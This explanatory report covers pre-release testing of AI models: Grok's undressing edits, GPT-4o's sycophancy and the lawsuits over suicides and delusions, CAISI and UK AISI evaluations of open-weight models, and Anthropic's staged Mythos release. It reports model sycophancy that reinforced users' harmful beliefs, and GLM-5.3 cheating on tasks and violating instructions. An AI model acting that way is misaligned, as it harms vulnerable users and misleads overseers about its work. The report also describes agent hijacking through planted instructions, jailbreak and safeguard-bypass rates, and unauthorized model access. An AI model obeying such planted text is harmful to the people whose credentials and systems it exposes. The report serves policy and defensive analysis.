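Outside testers would almost certainly have caught the problem with Grok's image editing. A tester could have uploaded a photo of a consenting adult, asked Grok to put the person in a bikini, and seen within minutes that it complied. The misuse was also predictable. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* traces government efforts against such tools back to around 2019, when an app for undressing women in photos appeared. Laws against child abuse imagery restrict what testers can try with pictures of children, but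 a tool that undresses any adult on request already lacks the necessary safeguard.

It is less clear that testing would have prevented the harm. By December 31, Copyleaks had measured the problem and the images were public on xAI's sister platform, yet the first restriction came nine days after that date and the broader one two weeks after it. A confidential warning before launch would have put less pressure on xAI than the public outcry did. Testing would have protected people only if xAI had been willing to hold the feature back or someone else had the power to force it to.

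The main obstacle with GPT-4o was that nobody was assigned to look for the problem. OpenAI used outside red-teamers for potentially frontier models and for risky new product features, and a personality update to an existing model seems to have been neither. A waiting period that applied only to new models would not have covered the update either. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and sycophancy could have increased gradually from one to the next.

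Outside testers who knew to look for sycophancy would probably have found it. Users noticed it within days, and a single request was enough to produce the affirmations about hunger. But one flattering answer would have been weak evidence that the update had changed the model, since earlier versions of GPT-4o also flattered people at times. Testers would have needed to ask the old and new versions the same questions many times and compare how often each endorsed a bad idea. This would take a few days at most, but testers who spend a short period of access checking for hacking and biological weapons risks would be unlikely to think of it.

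### Harm that builds up over months

Users could recognize both of these faults in a single answer or image, but emotional dependence on a chatbot, and delusions that it reinforces, can develop over weeks or months of conversation, and the person affected may be the last to notice. In its first account of the April update, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Common Sense Media also warned that Grok encourages continued use and unhealthy attachment by having users reach relationship levels and keep up "streaks" to unlock special clothing.

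Many of the detailed public accounts of this kind of harm come from lawsuits against OpenAI. Many of them concern GPT-4o well beyond the days when the April update was live. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, sued on August 26, 2025, more than 15 months after GPT-4o's launch. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into hopelessness, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that ChatGPT gradually became his confidant and therapist. They say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations automatically, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material.

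Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. If the plaintiffs can prove this, the problem in 2024 was that OpenAI disregarded its own people's findings, as it did on a smaller scale with the expert testers in April 2025.

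Other suits involve delusions. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid beliefs and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who says GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking. In October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits on behalf of two people who it alleges developed psychosis after ChatGPT manipulated them for several months.

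Tech Justice Law also represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. The family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations over three months and persuaded him that life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Many of those exchanges might have looked harmless to a tester who saw them one at a time.

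These accounts come from plaintiffs and their lawyers, who have reason to present the worst parts of long conversations. The accounts also can't establish how much ChatGPT raised the risk of delusion or suicide. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will become delusional or die by suicide for reasons unrelated to it, and people in distress may use chatbots more often. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow similar people for months and compare those who used different versions of the model or none.

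Few access windows are long enough for such a study. Habib talked to ChatGPT for longer than even GPT-4o's window of about two and a half months. After launch, developers can look for slowly developing harm more easily than outsiders can, because they can see how a user's conversations change over time. Outsiders usually can't see this unless users share their records or a court orders the company to hand them over.

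### Where the lawsuits stand

California's courts have consolidated many of the suits in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The consolidated group had 12 cases in June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

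OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, whereas people harmed by a service generally have to prove negligence. The families reply that OpenAI made design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, and that these are product defects.

A separate federal case over the Soelberg deaths is going ahead. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it in favor of the state proceedings, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned the overlap between the courts and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

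State governments have sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026, eight more states on October 14, and Texas on October 23. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without foundation that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states also allege that the company rushed from one model release to the next with too little safety testing, and that they treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it tried to make users dependent. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or illnesses.

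## Models that cannot be recalled: DeepSeek, Kimi and other open-weight releases

OpenAI dealt with the sycophantic GPT-4o by switching back to the previous version. A developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its parameters, or weights. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have published many of the leading open-weight models. Outside testers evaluated these models faster in 2026 than in 2025, but still mostly after the weights were public.

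### What a developer gives up

Most of the safeguards around a model like GPT-5.6 run on the developer's own servers. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor how people use every copy, ban users, fix safeguards as others find holes in them, or withdraw the model. The trained refusals come with the weights, but users can often train them away cheaply. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people can keep using and sharing the old one.

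Developers cannot recall an open-weight model because users have their own copies. Having a copy also lets users run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change. Safety researchers can examine its internals, which few outsiders can do with a closed model.

Nobody can take a dangerous ability away from people who have already downloaded an open-weight model, so safety findings that come after release are mainly useful to people other than the developer. Businesses can add filters or choose another model, and defenders can repair software that the model might attack. Capability tests also matter more than safeguard tests for these models, since a determined user will get past the refusals.

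### DeepSeek R1: eleven days and eight months

DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. CAISI published its evaluation of R1 on September 30, 253 days after the model's release. The evaluation also covered two newer DeepSeek models: R1-0528, which had been public for 125 days, and V3.1, which had been public for about 40.

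CAISI compared the three with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss (an open-weight model) and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. The widest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1.

The models differed more on security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

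After Cisco's test, the jailbreak result can't have surprised many people. The hijacking result was probably more useful, because a business that knows about the weakness can limit what its agents are allowed to do. But many developers had already chosen their model, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

CAISI did the work in response to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its report came out about ten weeks after the plan, so the 253 days overstate how long CAISI took.

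### Shorter delays, narrower tests

CAISI's later evaluations came out sooner. The table counts days from the publication of the weights.

| Model | Weights public | CAISI's evaluation | Days | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 | Ability, cost, security, censorship |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 125 | Same |
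| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 40 | Same |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 | Ability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | About 5–11 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 8, 2026 (completed) | 22 | Ability, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | Due by July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 (with UK AISI) | 4 before the due date | Hacking |
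| GLM-5.3 | About August 28, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | About 20 | Hacking |

The range for V4 Pro comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which dates the release to the week before April 30. The 22-day gap for GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model, is a minimum. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a stock market figure from July 17, so this version came out at least 31 days after the weights.

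Evaluations became faster partly because they included fewer tests. The V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking reports contain no jailbreak tests, and the Kimi K3 results are preliminary. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which covered hijacking and safeguards as well as ability, took longer than the V4 Pro report.

Even a quick capability test can correct a developer's account. DeepSeek's figures showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as two-month-old US models, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier, close to GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. One possible reason for the wider gap on PortBench is that developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not.

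How much a delay matters also depends on how many people use the model. A month after its release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same point, according to CAISI. The five-week wait for its test results therefore probably exposed far fewer people than the eight-month wait for R1's. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored lower than GPT-5 on the hacking benchmark Cybench, with 40% against 73.5%.

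Private testers can be quicker than governments. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had evaluated GLM-5.2 by June 25, nine days after its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

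CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it with no malicious purpose stated. A tester who only asked questions would have overestimated its safeguards. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test a version with the refusals removed.

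### Testing before the weights are out

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Because the model was available through a hosted service first, outsiders had up to 11 days to test it while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on the seventh day. The hosting arrangements limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run.

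One test was an attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In another test, it failed to run its own code through any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models succeeded with 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

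On August 14, 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training.

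According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only if whoever runs the model uses them, and a hacker with a private copy has no reason to. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported a month after the weights came out that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed. Irregular has no such stake in Z.ai's reputation. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Irregular reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 had succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, had violated its instructions.

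Some of the most worrying evidence took the longest to appear. On October 30, about nine weeks after the weights came out, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 compromised six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 worth of computing. Mozilla can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, but Z.ai can't remove the ability from copies of the model. Two weeks with security partners may have been enough to find flaws in GLM-5.3's refusals, but research like this seems to need longer.

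Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI evaluated the model under adversarial fine-tuning, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. It retrained the model as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. For an open-weight model, this is a more relevant test than trying jailbreaks on the unmodified version.

### Safety testing or trade policy?

CAISI presented its DeepSeek results in a way that left the agency open to the criticism that it was serving trade policy. The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, describing the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also reported on cost, market adoption and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. These findings might matter to a buyer, but they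 have little to do with whether a model helps criminals. CAISI was also carrying out a plan whose stated aims include American leadership in AI.

CAISI's methods address the suspicion of bias. Its V4 Pro report says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out errors in its setup. Some of its findings favor the Chinese models. V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. UK AISI, which doesn't answer to Lutnick, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

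The measurements therefore look sound, though the choice of what to measure and how to announce it was political. CAISI's comparisons can also confuse the effect of open weights with that of a model's country of origin. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the US models were all closed and had their developers' classifiers switched on, so open weights may explain some of the difference in results. A comparison with American open-weight models would help to separate the two effects.

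### How long a closed model's lead lasts

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open model with the first closed model to reach its score on an index of benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other indexes give somewhat different results, and Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

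The gap is wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for models from most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

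These figures measure how old the best open model's abilities are on a given day, so they grow until a better open model appears. The length of a closed model's lead is more useful for judging what a hold could achieve. Fable 5.1's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro lasted 64 days, from Fable's launch to the publication of Kimi's weights on November 4. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, so if Epoch AI counted back from October, the lead over that model probably lasted about five months.

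Suppose a company finishes a closed model with new hacking abilities and delays its launch by 30 days so that testers and selected defenders can use it first. If a comparable open-weight model would arrive five months after the original launch date, the public has neither model during the delay. The delay does not necessarily postpone the open-weight release, so defenders still have about five months in total before anyone can download similar abilities without enforceable safeguards. If the open-weight model were only 64 days behind, the delay would take up nearly half of that time.

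A hold might also delay the open model. Developers can train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation, but only once the public can use the rival's model. If the open model depends on distillation, a 30-day hold could push the deadline back by up to 30 days. Nobody seems to have measured how much open-weight developers depend on distillation.

Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models undercuts the case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, a strong hacking model that Anthropic had given only to selected users. The argument is convincing against a restriction meant to last for years, since withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. It is less convincing against a delay of weeks or a few months, which gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers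 get comparable tools. UK AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, and according to its measurements the gap has been shrinking.

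## Claude Mythos Preview: defenders given access before the public

Defenders benefit most from a delay before launch if they can use the model while attackers cannot. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organizations so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, and withdrew it after three days. The staged release worked as a waiting period, although Anthropic had not set its length in advance.

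### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

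UK AISI published its own results within a week. Willison (2026) linked to them on April 14 in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

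A newer checkpoint did better a month later. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten. The networks in the first evaluation, like those in the Kimi K3 test, had no active defenders.

The first of these findings came out eight weeks before Fable 5 launched, so the public learned what this class of model could do before it could use one. But the findings covered only the model's abilities, not the safeguards for general release, which Anthropic was still developing.

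### Why Anthropic withheld it, and who got it

Anthropic held the model back because attackers could use it as easily as defenders and no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without protections. Anthropic therefore aimed to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

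Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud division, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

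On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the "highly robust safeguards" needed for a general release. Fable 5 came out a week later. Pixee's *The Week Writing Code and Finding Bugs Both Got Cheap* (2026) says that developers in general got Fable 5, while security partners got Mythos 5, a version with its hacking abilities unlocked. Even if the safeguards were nearly finished on June 2, outsiders would have had little time to test the final version.

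### How many flaws were repaired before launch

The last full count before launch is from May 22. The table combines figures from that day's *Project Glasswing* update (Anthropic, 2026) with a patch count from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The last row comes from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and covers flaws found by any Claude model. "Serious" means high or critical severity.

| Software and date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
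|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' software, serious flaws, May 22 | Over 10,000 | Not applicable | Not public |
| Open-source, serious flaws, May 22 | 6,202 | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source, all flaws, May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Open-source, all flaws, November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The dashboard's count of open-source patches had reached 421 by about the end of August. If maintainers worked at a steady pace from May 22, they had patched roughly 150 of the flaws by launch day. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found only 27 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed public list on June 9.

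The partners probably repaired far more, since they could work on their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. But nobody has published how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws had patches by June 9. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

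The number of serious flaws may also be too high. Outside security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source candidates by May 22. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%.

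Epoch AI counted publicly listed vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organizations and found over 3.5 times as many serious ones in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Part of the rise may reflect greater interest in looking for bugs. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

### The precedent in vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of Anthropic's problem. Someone who finds a flaw can publish it at once, which helps attackers before a patch exists, or keep it secret, which leaves the vendor with little reason to hurry. The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish after a fixed time, often 90 days.

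*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, in which a coordinator sets a deadline for disclosing a flaw and the vendor decides when to patch it. A longer deadline gives the vendor more time but less pressure to finish, and users stay exposed to anyone who discovers the flaw independently. The best deadline is therefore longer than zero but not unlimited. The delay helps only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before they find it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw.

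AI has weakened all of these conditions, and the deadlines are getting shorter. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut its deadline for publishing them to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now sometimes derive an attack from a patch almost immediately. Project Zero chose a gradual change because vendors warned that a sudden one would expose unrepaired flaws, and that some vendors might give up on deadlines they could not meet.

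Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a sharper cut to the disclosure deadline, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic has seen more cases of different people finding the same flaw. It also admitted that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without being published, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. A deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if they expect it to be extended.

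A staged release applies this reasoning to a tool that finds flaws. One vendor can usually repair a given flaw, but a withheld model can find thousands across hundreds of projects, and many of the people who must repair them don't have access to it. Partners in Project Glasswing also had no published launch date to work toward.

### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues treat the release decision as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing a window of *W* weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If *W* = 0, both get the new model at once. The lab can also withhold it from both.

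The defender and attacker then race over the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to either find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from the shipped patch. Each player attempts one step a week, with a chance of success set by a rate κ (kappa). An attacker with an exploit can do damage every week, in proportion to the share of users without the patch.

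The lab's payoff is

*U*<sub>Lab</sub> = *u*<sub>Def</sub> − *c*<sub>delay</sub> × ℓ

Here *u*<sub>Def</sub> is the defender's welfare, which falls with damage and the cost of defensive work. ℓ is the number of weeks for which the attacker lacks the new model, equal to *W* in a staged release, and *c*<sub>delay</sub> is the cost of each week. Extending the window by a week is worthwhile if

*u*<sub>Def</sub>(*W* + 1) − *u*<sub>Def</sub>(*W*) > *c*<sub>delay</sub>

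In words, the extra week must improve the defender's position by more than it costs to withhold the model.

To estimate κ, Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. Their average estimates were as follows.

| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
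| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with success rate κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus a week to ship the patch, or about 10.2 weeks, so the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks, so the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit.

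Nine weeks is too short to secure that whole advantage. At these rates, the defender has a 52% chance of having shipped the patch by the end of week nine. An attacker using Opus 4.6 has a 48% chance of having an exploit by then, compared with 77% for one using Mythos Preview. These figures exclude exploits derived from patches.

In the full model, giving both attackers and defenders increasingly capable AI models made attacks more frequent and hardly changed the defender's welfare, but giving the defender a head start helped. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks when the two sides contested two flaws and 12 weeks when they contested one. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates of κ, a staged release beat the alternatives in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the pair of models.

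The exact length of the early-access window deserves little weight. There were no public data on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range in which an intermediate window is best. They present the result as support for giving defenders early access, not as a precise duration. Their analysis also assumes a single defender who always gets the new AI model early, and an attacker who cannot get anything better than the old one until the window closes.

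### What changes if attackers can get a substitute

Commey asks what happens if attackers can steal a model, copy its abilities through distillation or use a rival's release. In this analysis, a social planner chooses between keeping the model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, and publishing the weights immediately, with or without safeguards. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who will look for a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easily available, and also includes a broad population of defenders.

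Under restriction, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after a random time *T*<sub>S</sub> and defenders without access after *T*<sub>D</sub>. The rates λ<sub>S</sub> and λ<sub>D</sub> (lambda) describe how quickly this happens, with average waits of 1/λ<sub>S</sub> and 1/λ<sub>D</sub> years. The main condition is

λ<sub>S</sub> > λ<sub>D</sub>

If it holds, restricting access gives sophisticated attackers more time with the ability than excluded defenders get, when earlier access is given more weight. At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for these attackers and 0.70 for these defenders, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. Restricting access could still be the better policy, because publishing the weights would also equip opportunistic attackers and could not be undone.

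A head start for selected defenders succeeds only if they deploy their protection, at time *T*<sub>P</sub>, before attackers find a substitute and before public release at time τ (tau). If defenders deploy at rate μ (mu), the probability is

Pr(*T*<sub>P</sub> < min{*T*<sub>S</sub>, τ}) = μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win the race with unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the release. The table applies the formula to several windows. Two weeks is Anthropic's average for patching a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found, and 4.8 months is Commey's illustrative deployment time.

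| Window | Defenders take 2 weeks, attackers 12.6 months | Defenders take 4.8 months, attackers 12.6 months | Defenders take 4.8 months, attackers 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | 18% | 17% |
| 63 days (Project Glasswing) | 96% | 33% | 28% |
| 168 days | 96% | 58% | 42% |
| One year | 96% | 70% | 45% |

In a nine-week window, the defenders' speed matters far more than the attackers'. Extra months help defenders who are slow, but they help much less if attackers can find a substitute within four months.

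Commey also compared the policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Early access for defenders was best in 31% of them, and immediate open weights with safeguards was best in 44%, but these shares changed considerably with the range of assumptions. Neither formal model covers the way Anthropic ended the window, which was to launch a closed model with safeguards that stay in place. If those safeguards work, ordinary attackers don't get the full ability on launch day, and the wait is useful partly because it gives the developer time to build them.

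### Whether defenders patch in time

The two-week average in the table is probably too favorable because it presumably includes only flaws that already had patches. On May 22, 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers had patches. Even in November, maintainers had patched only 12% of all the flaws reported to them, though some of the reports were new and Anthropic may not know of every patch.

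The main shortage was of people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic or an outside firm usually reproduced each flaw and wrote a report before a maintainer, often a volunteer, started on a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Garrity calculated that sending maintainers all the candidate flaws would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first 60 days. Companies moved faster on code they controlled, using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

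Nine weeks was therefore long enough for a well-staffed company to fix many of the flaws in its own software, but not for volunteers to fix all of theirs. More time would have helped the volunteers only if they also had more help with checking and patching. Users also remain at risk after a patch ships, because attackers can study it before everyone has installed it.

### Whether attackers lacked the model

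At least one group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described them as a few members of a private online forum. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, according to Fortune (2026). They still had access when Bloomberg reported this on April 21, two weeks after the announcement, but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

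This group apparently did no damage, but a criminal or state hacker who got in the same way would have had the ability throughout those two weeks. In Commey's model, the attackers' waiting time would have been zero.

Attackers could also do some of the same work with public models. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Garrity found 18 flaws that had already been patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others were finding the same flaws. Public models took longer to come closer to Mythos Preview's full capabilities. Kimi K3, whose weights were due 111 days after the Glasswing announcement, completed UK AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts, so it was still weaker than Mythos Preview had been in April. Defenders therefore probably did have a nine-week head start over most attackers.

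### Who was left out

All eleven outside partners that Anthropic named in April were based in the United States. There is a good argument for starting with large software makers, because one patch from Microsoft or Apple can protect users outside Project Glasswing. But smaller companies and organizations abroad also run other software, which they had to defend without the model. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, lacked access while the forum group had it, according to Tech Brew (2026).

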